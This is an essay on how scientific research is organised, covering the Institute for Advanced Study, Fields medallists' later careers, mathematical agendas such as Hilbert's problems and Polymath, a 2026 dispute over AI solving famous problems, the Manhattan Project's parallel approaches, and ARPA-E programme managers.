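Robbert Dijkgraaf, a physicist who later directed the Institute, wrote that Flexner had unintentionally enabled the nuclear and digital revolutions by setting up his "paradise for scholars". This is about half right for the computer. Flexner's design gave von Neumann a secure post from which to begin, but the money came largely from people who wanted calculations done, and the Institute's own scholars dropped the subject as soon as they could.

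### Feynman, Hamming and the visitors

The physicist Richard Feynman, who watched the Institute's professors as a graduate student at Princeton, pitied them in his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). Every researcher goes through periods without ideas, he wrote, and a teacher in such a period is at least doing something useful. Students' questions also lead the teacher to reconsider old problems, sometimes with a new thought. A professor at the Institute had no students, no experimenters nearby and no questions from outside, so he could only sit and feel guilty. Feynman refused an offer from the Institute even though it included a half-time post at the university to address this objection.

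Hamming argued in his 1986 talk that the Institute had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created. He compared what people did before and after they arrived, and judged that they had gone from superb to only good.

Hamming's comparison of scientists' work before and after they joined the Institute is unfair to it. The Institute hired people just after they had done something superb, which usually takes both ability and luck. The ability lasts for a while, but there is no reason to expect the same luck twice, so the average recruit would have done less impressive work in the next ten years anywhere. They were also getting older. Hamming would have needed to compare them with equally brilliant people whom the Institute hadn't hired.

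Defenders of the Institute also answer that professors are a small minority there. Most of the people are members, who come for a year or two, often early in their careers, and then return to universities where they have plenty of students. Feynman's objection hardly applies to them, because a year is too short to go stale, and the other visitors are a large part of the attraction. Michael Atiyah came from Cambridge in 1955, aged 26, and met Friedrich Hirzebruch, Raoul Bott and Isadore Singer, with whom he did much of his most important work over the next two decades. Atiyah might have met them anyway, and the members are as carefully selected as the professors. Still, a break from duties plausibly helps most when it is short and the person has somewhere to take the new ideas.

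### What Fields medallists do after the prize

In *Prizes and Productivity* (2013), the economists Borjas and Doran made the kind of comparison Hamming needed, though for a prize instead of a job. The Fields Medal goes to mathematicians aged 40 or under. It comes with only about $15,000, but winners can expect job offers, research money and a reputation that later failures can't do much to damage. Borjas and Doran studied what the winners did with this extra freedom.

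Winning the Fields Medal is partly a matter of luck. Committees award it only every four years, to at most four people, and the age limit is strict. Oded Schramm, a mathematician whom many people expected to win, was born three weeks too early to be eligible in 2002. Some non-winners should therefore have been just as good as the medallists. Borjas and Doran looked for them among the winners of six other major prizes and found 86. They kept the 43 whose work from their eligible years drew the most citations per year, and compared these contenders with 47 medallists. Before the age of 40, both groups published about 3.4 papers a year. Since both groups had been doing exceptional work, a return to ordinary luck should have affected them equally.

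After the medal year, the medallists' output fell by about 1.4 papers a year relative to the contenders', or by 24 percent in another version of the estimate. Their papers also drew fewer citations on average. The chance that a medallist's papers in a given year would reach the top half percent for citations fell by about 16 percentage points relative to the contenders.

Borjas and Doran then classified the papers by subject, using the American Mathematical Society's 73 fields. They called a paper unfamiliar if it lay outside the author's two main early fields and the fifteen fields most closely related to each. Before the medal year, about 5 percent of papers by both the medallists and the contenders were unfamiliar. Afterwards, the figure rose to 10 percent for the contenders and 25 percent for the medallists.

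Unfamiliar papers take longer, by about a fifth of a year each. Borjas and Doran put the medal's effect at about 15 percentage points, which for someone writing four papers a year means 0.6 more unfamiliar papers. Those papers cost

0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of a year,

or 12 percent of the medallist's time, and this is where they got their conclusion that moves into unfamiliar topics explain about half of the 24 percent fall. It is a rough figure. Their main estimates run from 16 to 21 percentage points for the effect of the medal, and from 0.16 to 0.23 years for the delay, so the share could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. They suggested that the medallists also took more leisure. Invitations and committee work seem at least as likely to me­rit some of the blame.

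Lower output need not mean that the medallists chose badly. Stephen Smale won the medal for work in topology, then astonished a young physicist by saying that he was working on oscillators, which physicists considered an elementary subject. He was building the mathematical foundations of chaos theory. René Thom went on to develop catastrophe theory, and David Mumford took up the mathematics of vision. These were the only cases Borjas and Doran knew of in which a great pure mathematician of the period went on to put a distant applied subject on a mathematical footing, and all three men did so after winning the medal. Borjas and Doran's citation data also covered only citations made since 2000 in a limited set of journals, including the most important ones in mathematics. The data could easily understate the influence of a medallist whose new readers were biologists or engineers.

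On the other hand, three famous successes don't show that the average move was worthwhile, and the fall in very highly cited papers is a bad sign even allowing for the limits of the data. Medallists have proved their research taste in one part of mathematics, and it may not carry over to others. The study also can't compare freedom with direction, because the contenders were also very free to choose their own problems. The medallists had even more freedom, and they moved further from their earlier work.

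### Agendas without managers

Most university mathematicians choose their own problems, yet large numbers of them sometimes work on the same question for decades. Polanyi thought scientists could coordinate simply by adjusting to each other's published results. Mathematicians do this, but they also write agendas and try to persuade others to follow them.

David Hilbert wrote the best-known list of open problems in mathematics. He presented ten at a congress in Paris in 1900, and the published version contained 23. The profession did not vote on the problems, and Hilbert had only his reputation to offer, not money. Hermann Weyl, his former student and later a professor at the Institute, wrote that anyone who solved one joined the honours class of mathematicians. That recognition was apparently enough to get mathematicians to work on them.

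Some of Hilbert's problems were precise. His student Max Dehn settled the third, about cutting up solids and reassembling them, within months. Others, such as the sixth, which called for putting physics on an axiomatic basis, were hardly problems at all. The tenth was not quite precise, because it asked for a procedure to decide whether any given equation of a certain type has whole-number solutions, and mathematicians had no exact definition of a procedure until 1936. Without that definition, nobody in 1900 could have proved that no such procedure exists. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970. Hilbert also said little about topology, which became one of the century's main subjects, but this did no obvious harm because nobody had to follow the list.

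In January 1967, Robert Langlands, aged 30, sent a handwritten letter of 17 pages to André Weil, a professor at the Institute, and told him to throw it away if he didn't care for speculation. Langlands conjectured that certain objects in number theory match objects in the study of highly symmetric functions, a distant part of mathematics, so that a hopeless question about one might become a manageable question about the other. Some cases were precise from early on, but the general version relied partly on objects that nobody had yet constructed, so mathematicians also had to work out how to state the conjectures.

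The Langlands programme's questions are less clearly defined than the precise problems on Hilbert's list, but the programme has held together for more than half a century. People joined because parts of it kept turning out to be true. Borjas and Doran credit Langlands, who never won a Fields Medal, with making possible the work of at least two mathematicians who did, Laurent Lafforgue and Ngô Bảo Châu. Ngô proved the "fundamental lemma", a step that Langlands had expected to be fairly easy but that held people up for decades. The shared agenda was also compatible with very solitary work. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, worked on it almost entirely in secret for seven years, but he used a theorem of Langlands's and proved a case of the sort of correspondence the programme predicts.

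Daniel Gorenstein came closest to being a manager. Groups are the mathematical description of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. Mathematicians wanted a complete list of them. In lectures in Chicago in 1972, Gorenstein set out a sixteen-step plan for producing one, when many specialists thought that goal was very far off. The question was entirely clear, and earlier theorems had suggested a method, but several unexpected groups had yet to be discovered. Gorenstein kept track of who was working on which step and encouraged people to take on the missing ones. About a hundred mathematicians contributed, in more than ten thousand journal pages, and in the early 1980s he announced that the classification was complete.

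The proof of the classification of finite simple groups still had a gap. One mathematician had been responsible for a difficult case and had stopped before finishing a manuscript of about 800 pages. Gorenstein could not order him to finish it or assign anyone else, and by then many group theorists had moved on to other subjects. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than a thousand pages. A manager with a budget might have dealt with the problem in 1985, but that manager would have needed to believe in Gorenstein's plan in 1972, when most experts didn't.

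In 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, tried something more open, which he called Polymath. He posted a problem on his blog and invited anyone to help solve it in the comments, however small or half-baked the contribution. The first problem concerned a version of noughts and crosses in many dimensions, where a player who fills a fixed share of the cells must complete a line, given enough dimensions. Mathematicians had known since 1991 that this was true, but Gowers wanted a more elementary proof, so only the method was missing. Twenty-seven people wrote about 800 comments, and after 37 days Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded.

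A later Polymath project very quickly improved on two big ideas that came from individuals. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 70 million of each other. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, organised a Polymath project to lower that number, and the participants got it down to 4,680. Then James Maynard, a young researcher also working alone, found a different method that gave 600, and the group combined it with their own work to reach 246. Polymath's failures are unusually easy to study because everyone can read the comments. One project, on a problem of Paul Erdős, stalled in 2010, and Tao solved the problem in 2015 with the help of one of the group's partial results.

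Nobody in these four cases could hire or fire the participants, and there was little need to, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. A stranger's blog contribution or a letter full of guesses can eventually be judged on its merits. Mathematicians agree less about what proofs are for, and in 2026 that disagreement became a public quarrel.

### Famous problems as targets for AI

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, in imitation of Hilbert. Hong (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that thousands of AI agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours.

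Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Solving one of these "landmarks and lighthouses", as they called them, had been a sure sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. They argued that a solution was therefore a good proxy for understanding, which they considered the real goal, but would no longer be one if a company could produce it without the rest of that process. They feared that the mass production of true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

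The medallists offered no measurements, and it was probably too early for any. The classification of finite simple groups gives their fear some support, but it also shows that the problem can arise without AI. Mathematicians left the subject once they thought it was finished, before anyone had properly digested the proof.

The companies' method may also discourage people from sharing unfinished work. Hong reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on related equations, accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing of his progress and of copying his approach. OpenAI denied having had access to his work. Whoever is right, people who find a promising approach have a reason to hide it, because a laboratory that learns of it can spend tens of millions of dollars to solve the problem first, as the Chinese outlet The Paper (2026) pointed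 out. Secrecy would undo the coordination Polanyi described, and a project like Polymath would make little sense if a company might solve the problem overnight.

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by September 16, but Gowers had not. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he agreed that there was a crisis but not that understanding is the goal and problem-solving only a tool. Some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others do the reverse. Gowers thought mathematics had been better off with both, and didn't want to tell a large fraction of the profession, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. One such problem-solver is Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and also didn't sign. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), that he most loves solving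 hard problems and being the first to do it, but he is also worried about the future of the field.

Other critics were less sympathetic. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, citing the classification. He thought that if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is itself a discovery. In the same article, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters more than results. But he pointed out that universities had spent decades rewarding people for publishing results, and he thought it odd to blame machines for becoming good at what the profession rewarded. András Juhász of Oxford argued in *AI and Mathematics* (2026), also on Proofs and Prompts, that nobody should keep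 problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

Juhász's point is hard to answer if the solution is what people want. The medallists' best reply is that people need understanding to know what to want next. Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so outsiders can't simply order answers from mathematicians, or presumably from machines, and skip the explanations. If Cohn is right, an AI company that works through a list of famous problems is using up agendas set by earlier mathematicians and doing little to produce the next one.

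Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, wants mathematicians to take charge of that next agenda. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), written after AI had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, an extension of part of Hilbert's eighth problem, he urged them to decide what they want to happen to mathematics instead of asking what will happen. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) similarly want universities to judge mathematicians less by priority and publication lists and more by their judgement and ability to explain. This would make research taste the main thing a mathematician is paid for. The proposal assumes that people will continue to have better taste than AI, but Doğan saw no reason to assume that AI will excel at proving theorems and remain poor at the rest of mathematics.

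## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, had a goal set by the government, almost unlimited money, and the authority to start and stop whole lines of work. Mathematicians who write research agendas, by contrast, can only hope that others will follow them. People who want a huge coordinated effort on some other problem often call for another Manhattan Project.

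Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, reviewed the project's main decisions using the official histories, Groves's memoirs and later scholarship. We know a lot about how the leaders made decisions because they left good records. It is much less clear whether another arrangement would have done better, since there was only one Manhattan Project, and Lenfle chose it because it was already the standard success story.

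### What people knew in 1942

The people who discovered nuclear fission were not trying to build a bomb. In late 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were studying what happens when neutrons strike uranium, and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner, their former colleague, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. The physicist Leo Szilard did have something like a mission. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and spent years looking for an element that would sustain one, but he tried the wrong elements.

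Szilard quickly saw that fission might make a bomb possible, and in 1939 he got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. The government adopted the goal that scientists had proposed, and by 1942 the project's leaders had no doubt about what they were trying to make.

The project's scientists were unsure how to make an atomic bomb. When a nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The project needed enough of a material that could sustain this chain reaction at very high speed, and it had two candidates. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium had been discovered only in 1941, and making it in quantity would require nuclear reactors, which nobody had yet built. Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the government's official report in 1945,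 recalled that in 1940 equally able physicists had often made conflicting predictions, and he called the subject at that time "an art, rather than a science".

On October 5, 1942, soon after taking charge, Groves asked the scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 percent. They told him they were probably right to within a factor of ten, so if they estimated a hundred pounds of plutonium, the real figure might be anywhere from ten pounds to a thousand. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

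This much ignorance was frightening for a man who had to order factories, but it was limited to the method and the outcome. The question was clear, and everyone in the room agreed on what the missing number meant and which measurements would improve it. They soon improved it, and by April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber could give new recruits estimates for both materials that turned out to be roughly right. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official record of the bomb laboratory, attributes their accuracy partly to luck.

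### Building before the research was done

In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders had five possible ways of producing fissile material, three for uranium and two for plutonium. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reports that they expected each to cost about $100 million. James Conant, a chemist and one of those leaders, thought all five looked equally promising, but that some might produce material six months or a year sooner than others. He warned that the project might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" if it dropped some of them at that stage.

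The leaders couldn't tell which solution to a task would work, so they took a parallel approach and pursued several at the same time. The plutonium programme was the most expensive example. Uranium was fairly well understood, but its isotopes were hard to separate. Plutonium was easier to separate chemically from the uranium around it, but scientists knew almost nothing else about it. Because the two materials were likely to cause different problems, each was a good backup for the other.

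The leaders did drop some options. In November 1942 they cancelled a plant that would have separated uranium in centrifuges, which had been among the favourites eleven months earlier. Scherer found that the rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. (Centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries that wanted enriched uranium.)

Groves also refused to wait for the research. By November 1942, the leaders had decided to skip the pilot stage and go straight to full-scale production, although no one had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago did so on December 2. At Hanford, in Washington State, the chemical company DuPont designed and built the plutonium plant while scientists were still working out the processes it would use. Groves wrote that the leaders always assumed success "long before there was any real basis for the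 assumption".

He did this to save time, since the Americans feared that Germany would get a bomb first. He told his staff to build both if they had one good method and one promising one. Lenfle thinks that with more time the leaders would have done more basic research first, as most managers with an ordinary budget would want to.

A new laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and built the bomb itself under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The laboratory started with three designs. Most of the effort went into a gun that would fire one piece of material into another, because engineers already knew a lot about guns. A small group studied implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides. An even smaller group worked on a fusion bomb, which Oppenheimer didn't expect to be ready during the war but thought too important to ignore.

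### The crisis of 1944

By the spring of 1944, the plans for a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb were both in trouble. None of the uranium plants was enriching uranium well enough. In April, Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. The plutonium's nuclei split spontaneously five times as often as those in an earlier sample made with a cyclotron, so a plutonium bomb built like a gun would start to react too early and fizzle. According to Lenfle, this left the project with a bomb design and a material that could not be used together.

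The measurements didn't change over the next few months, and on July 17 the leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun. Implosion was now the only design that could use the plutonium Hanford was going to produce. According to the US Department of Energy's history of the project, William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of ordnance, had given implosion a low priority, and Seth Neddermeyer had run the early tests in relative obscurity. Its prospects improved in late 1943, when von Neumann visited and argued that a faster implosion could work much better than Neddermeyer's. But in the summer of 1944 it still seemed unlikely to work.

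Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos in about two weeks. The laboratory had been structured around the gun design, and he now created one division to study the physics of implosion and another to develop the explosives. He also assigned theorists to attend the meetings of particular experimental groups and advise them. A single board had been trying to settle both technical and administrative questions, and he split it into one board for each. Specialised committees soon took over the technical board's work.

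The day after deciding to stop work on the plutonium gun, Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that the new results might still be wrong. As a small precaution against a mistaken measurement, he wanted the laboratory to keep the essential people and equipment for the next month and to be able to return to the gun without losing more than a month's work.

The project had rejected thermal diffusion early on as a method of enriching uranium, but the physicist Philip Abelson had continued to work on it for the Navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested that thermal diffusion might be useful even if it enriched uranium only slightly, because the other plants could start from its product. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By April 1945 the project's engineers had confirmed that the three methods, which had been rivals, worked best in sequence, with uranium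 going through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

Lenfle thinks this very probably saved the uranium bomb, though it is hard to check what would have happened otherwise. His broader point is well supported. Earlier writers had treated a parallel approach as a race in which the manager eventually picks a winner, but the Manhattan Project's leaders also moved people between approaches, added one they had previously rejected, and combined competing ones.

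The implosion bomb worked in a test on July 16, 1945. The United States dropped a gun-type uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki on August 9, and the two bombs killed more than 100,000 people.

### Open discussion behind a fence

Groves wanted each worker to know only what their own job required. Many of the scientists had already done war research under such rules and thought them very harmful. Hawkins and colleagues describe the work at Los Alamos as "intensive and highly organized research in a region that had been only schematically explored", where nobody could foresee many of the problems, so nobody could tell in advance who would need which information.

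The two sides compromised. Scientists could talk freely within the laboratory in return for accepting isolation on a remote mesa, censored mail and tight limits on travel. Oppenheimer started a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff could hear about the whole laboratory's work. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves complained about it and Oppenheimer defended it as good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians.

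Hawkins and colleagues thought the Los Alamos colloquium was the channel of communication hardest to justify on narrowly technical grounds, and valued it mainly for giving people a sense of common effort. Their view is more cautious than the claim, often made, that the colloquium proves open discussion solves hard problems. The everyday freedom to ask a colleague in another group for help was probably more useful, especially in August 1944, when many people had to take up unfamiliar work very quickly. But there was no second Los Alamos without open discussion to compare with the first, so we can't be sure how much it helped.

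The rules were much stricter between sites. The Nuclear Museum describes Groves as the only person who knew about the whole project, and nobody could travel from one site to another without his permission. In June 1943 he let Los Alamos exchange information with the Chicago laboratory about the chemistry and some nuclear properties of the materials, but not about when production quantities would arrive. The Los Alamos governing board complained of "blind operation" and said it couldn't make a sensible schedule without those dates. Groves finally let Oppenheimer visit the uranium plants in November.

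Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, had already resigned over this policy in April 1943. In a letter quoted in Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, he told Oppenheimer that it meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Groves had reason to be cautious, but secrecy did not stop two Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, from passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union, each without knowing about the other.

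Polanyi's jigsaw helps explain the difference. Scientists at Los Alamos, like the helpers in his example, could see one another's work. Elsewhere, each site knew only its own part of the project, and only Groves and a few others could see how the parts fitted together. This worked tolerably well for building a factory to a specification, but badly when one site's plans depended on another's results and someone at the top had to notice the connection.

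### When several attempts beat one

After the war, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, tried to work out when parallel approaches are worth the money. For example, if three approaches each have a 40 percent chance of success and fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 percent. A fourth such approach raises it to 87 percent.

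The gains shrink because each new approach helps only if all the others fail. The second adds 24 percentage points, the third about 14, the fourth about 9 and the fifth about 5, while each may cost as much as the first. RAND's researchers concluded that there was usually little to gain from trying more than three or four. But if each approach has only a 5 percent chance of success, the fourth adds almost as much as the first, and a sufficiently valuable goal can justify dozens of attempts.

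Shared causes of failure can do more damage to this calculation than the number of approaches. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that some common problem defeats every approach, and that each still has a 40 percent chance overall. Without the common problem, each must then succeed about 53 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success is

0.75 × (1 − 0.47³) ≈ 67 percent

with three approaches, and about 71 percent with four. No number of approaches can raise it above 75 percent. Scherer warns that this can easily happen when one organisation runs all the attempts and favours the same broad ideas in each. In 1942, five production methods gave no protection against the possibility that a fast chain reaction was impossible.

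Parallel work can sometimes save money as well as time. Scherer reworked an example that Nelson published in 1961, about an air force that wants a new fighter plane. Building a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. The design then has a 40 percent chance of being good, in which case finishing it costs $50 million and takes 20 months, and a 60 percent chance of being bad, in which case finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months. The last column below adds $1 million for every month before the plane is ready.

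| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one at a time | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

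A second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because it cuts the chance of being stuck with a bad design from 60 to 36 percent. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the best choice is to build three prototypes at once.

Scherer added the plan in the bottom row, which Nelson had left out. Under this plan, the air force builds one prototype and starts a second only if the first is bad. This is the cheapest plan if nobody is in a hurry, and on these figures it stays the best of the five until delay costs about half a million dollars a month. It also lets the second design avoid the first one's mistakes, which makes it more attractive still. Most researchers have time to work this way, although Groves did not.

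Some economists think people apply the wartime model too readily. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin argued in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels* that a "crash program" mentality leads governments to ask the wrong questions about subsidies for research into technologies such as liquid fuel from coal. They thought a government should set funding in stages, as it learns more.

The case for parallel work also depends on learning something early and cheaply. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended parallel work most strongly when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Klein, who led the RAND group, explained in *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962) that if a manager can find out whether a design is good only by spending the entire $100 million, there is no point in starting several and expecting to drop the bad ones.

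Klein had good reason to distrust first estimates. RAND had made about fifty case studies of military research projects, and he described six recent fighter planes in detail. Four ended up with different engines from those planned, three had different electronics, and only one had both the planned technology and the planned kind of role. He contrasted developing fighter planes, where developers still have to find good alternatives, with building a bridge, where engineers mostly choose among alternatives they already understand.

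Nelson later decided that the early models had missed something important. In the fighter example, the air force doesn't know which design is good, but it knows the possible outcomes and their odds. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) wrote that in many real cases the people involved "did not even imagine the path that actually unfolded". In the Manhattan Project, for example, nobody in 1942 could have assigned a probability to the three-step uranium process, because nobody had thought of it. The arithmetic is a good argument for trying more than one approach, but it leaves out much of what the leaders gained by doing so.

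### How project managers remembered it

Textbooks often say that modern project management began with the Manhattan Project. In the modern approach, managers are usually told to define the goal and the system at the start, then work in phases and decide at the end of each phase whether to continue. *Lost Roots of Project Management* (Lloyd, 2013) quotes one textbook's claim that the project displayed the "organization, planning and direction" typical of this approach.

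Lenfle and Loch (2010) argue in *Lost Roots* that the Manhattan Project and the first ballistic missile projects, whose goals were impossible when they began, succeeded through parallel trials and repeated changes of plan. RAND's economists understood this in the 1950s. But in the 1960s Robert McNamara's Defense Department imposed a system that emphasised control, and NASA and then the Project Management Institute, a professional body, made it the standard that most managers learned. When Lenfle and Loch tell experienced project managers what Groves did, the managers find it distasteful.

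The argument against standard planning is persuasive, since a manager who followed the standard method would have refused to build Hanford in 1943. But the textbooks are right about organisation and direction. Groves had more control over the project than almost any research manager has had since, and Lenfle himself calls a powerful central management indispensable, because someone had to understand all the approaches and decide when to stop or combine them. The later discipline lost the willingness to let a strong manager change the plan.

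The missile projects may also be a less clear-cut precedent than this suggests. *Lost Roots* groups them with the bomb. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* instead contrasts the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the Navy's submarine missile, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process, so the control-based model had some roots in the 1950s.

*The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management*, a post on the defence blog Acquisition Talk, draws on Lenfle and Loch to defend present-day military programmes that appear to duplicate each other, in areas such as AI and hypersonic weapons. The post is right that duplication can be valuable when nobody knows what will work. But two offices building much the same thing are not taking parallel approaches, and they will tend to fail for the same reasons.

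### Where the question itself is unknown

The Manhattan Project is poor evidence that a mission can make up for a field's lack of a paradigm, because its physicists agreed about what neutrons and nuclei were and would all have recognised a working bomb. Groves relied on that shared test in nearly every decision he made. He could compare uranium plants because they all produced the same substance, and Oppenheimer could abandon the plutonium gun because nobody disputed what the measurements meant.

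Combining the rival processes also required this agreement. One plant could take in another's uranium without either changing its process. Before Franklin, the three rival schools of electricity had nothing similar to pass to one another, and a director who funded them all would have had no obvious way to rank them. All three could also have failed for the same reason if they had misunderstood what needed explaining.

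The early work on implosion came closest to this situation. Gillier and Lenfle (2019), in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, found there was no theory of how an implosion weapon would work, so the first experimenters set off explosives to see what happened rather than to test hypotheses. They used the results to revise the theory and the next test together. So a mission-directed programme can make room for open-ended exploration. But these experimenters still knew they wanted an even, inward collapse, and they could see whether they had achieved it.

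Of the two methods that rescued the project in 1944, one was a backup that had been a low priority in its first months, and the other was a method that the project had rejected but the Navy had continued to develop. If Groves had controlled all American research on uranium and strictly enforced his early judgements, he might have had neither. In a field with more basic disagreements, a director's early judgements would presumably be worse, and there would be more reason to leave some researchers outside the programme.

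The years before 1938 better show what money can do when people are asking the wrong question. Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but they thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Physicists thought this was implausible and didn't follow it up. They were wrong, although a similar judgment later led them to ignore Lord Rayleigh's energetic hydrogen atoms, and in that case they were right. A well-funded programme in 1935 could have bombarded far more uranium, but its director would probably have asked the leading physicists what to look for, and they didn't think the nucleus could break apart that way.

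## DARPA and ARPA-E

The Manhattan Project was a single emergency effort, but since 1958 the United States has had a permanent agency that regularly starts mission-directed programmes, most of them far smaller. The Department of Defense created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, or ARPA, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and told it to prevent further technological surprises. ARPA became DARPA in 1972, when it added "Defense" to its name. By 2018 it was spending about $3 billion a year through roughly 100 programme managers. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so the managers fund researchers in universities, companies and government laboratories.

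A DARPA programme manager decides which problem to attack, which teams to fund and whether to keep funding them, so the model depends mainly on the manager's research taste. At most other public funding agencies, researchers propose ideas, a panel of other researchers scores them, and the winners manage their own work. Azoulay and colleagues argue that researchers' loss of freedom may do less harm at DARPA than it would elsewhere, because the manager does much of the exploring.

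One manager, quoted in slides by Fuchs, described how this works. A researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, brought in a graph with two data points, showing how an electrical property of silicon changed as he mixed in germanium. "Two dots don't make a program," the manager told him, and asked for a third. The researcher faxed it the next day and got a small grant. The manager also called a contact at IBM, learned that people there were looking at the same thing, and gave them about $2 million. The idea came from the researchers, but it took someone talking to all of them to notice that several groups had it.

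### One programme from start to finish

Congress authorised ARPA-E in 2007 to do for energy what DARPA does for defence, and outsiders have seen much more of its records than of DARPA's. Its programme managers, called programme directors, come from universities, companies and other parts of government, and the agency can hire them outside the usual civil service rules. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), they serve renewable three-year terms. People who will soon leave have little reason to build a record of safe choices, though they also have less to lose if a programme fails.

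A new manager may spend up to 18 months designing a single programme. They talk to researchers and companies, hold workshops, and then pitch the idea to the agency's leaders, who either accept it or ask for more work. A typical programme might give ten teams $3 million each for three years. If the design takes the full 18 months, the projects will be only half finished when the manager's three-year term ends, and somebody else may have to manage teams they didn't choose.

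In 2010, ARPA-E announced one of its early programmes, Batteries for Electrical Energy Storage in Transportation (BEEST). According to *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024), the agency set aside $35 million for electric car batteries that would cost $250 or less per kilowatt-hour, at a time when lithium-ion systems cost $800 to $1,200. The batteries also had to store more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram. Although anyone could check whether a battery met these targets, nobody knew which design would. ARPA-E funded several approaches in parallel: new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries that didn't use lithium.

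Applicants to ARPA-E first send the agency short concept papers. The agency asks outside experts for their opinions and encourages some applicants to write full proposals. A new set of reviewers scores these from one to five for impact, technical merit, qualifications and management, and the applicants can reply to the reviewers' comments. The manager then reads everything and recommends which projects to fund. The agency's director makes the formal decision but almost always follows the manager's recommendation. Goldstein and Kearney's data include 74 full proposals to BEEST, of which ARPA-E chose nine, including some with low scores.

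Each team negotiates milestones and a budget before it starts, and reports to the manager every quarter. Managers often change the milestones as they learn more. The law also requires them to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, and a team that misses a major milestone is much more likely to lose its funding. But managers extended projects more often than they cut them short. Among 165 projects that ended by 2015, the average length grew from 2.2 years to 2.7, and the average award from $2.1 million to $2.4 million.

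### Projects that reviewers would have rejected

ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but does not require managers to follow them, so Goldstein and Kearney could compare managers' choices with those a panel would have made. They had 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31 percent. For each programme, they ranked the proposals by average score and treated the top ones as the panel's choices, taking as many as the manager had funded.

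About 55 percent of the completed projects had scored below the cutoff. If managers had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 69 percent, so they agreed with the reviewers only somewhat more than chance would predict.

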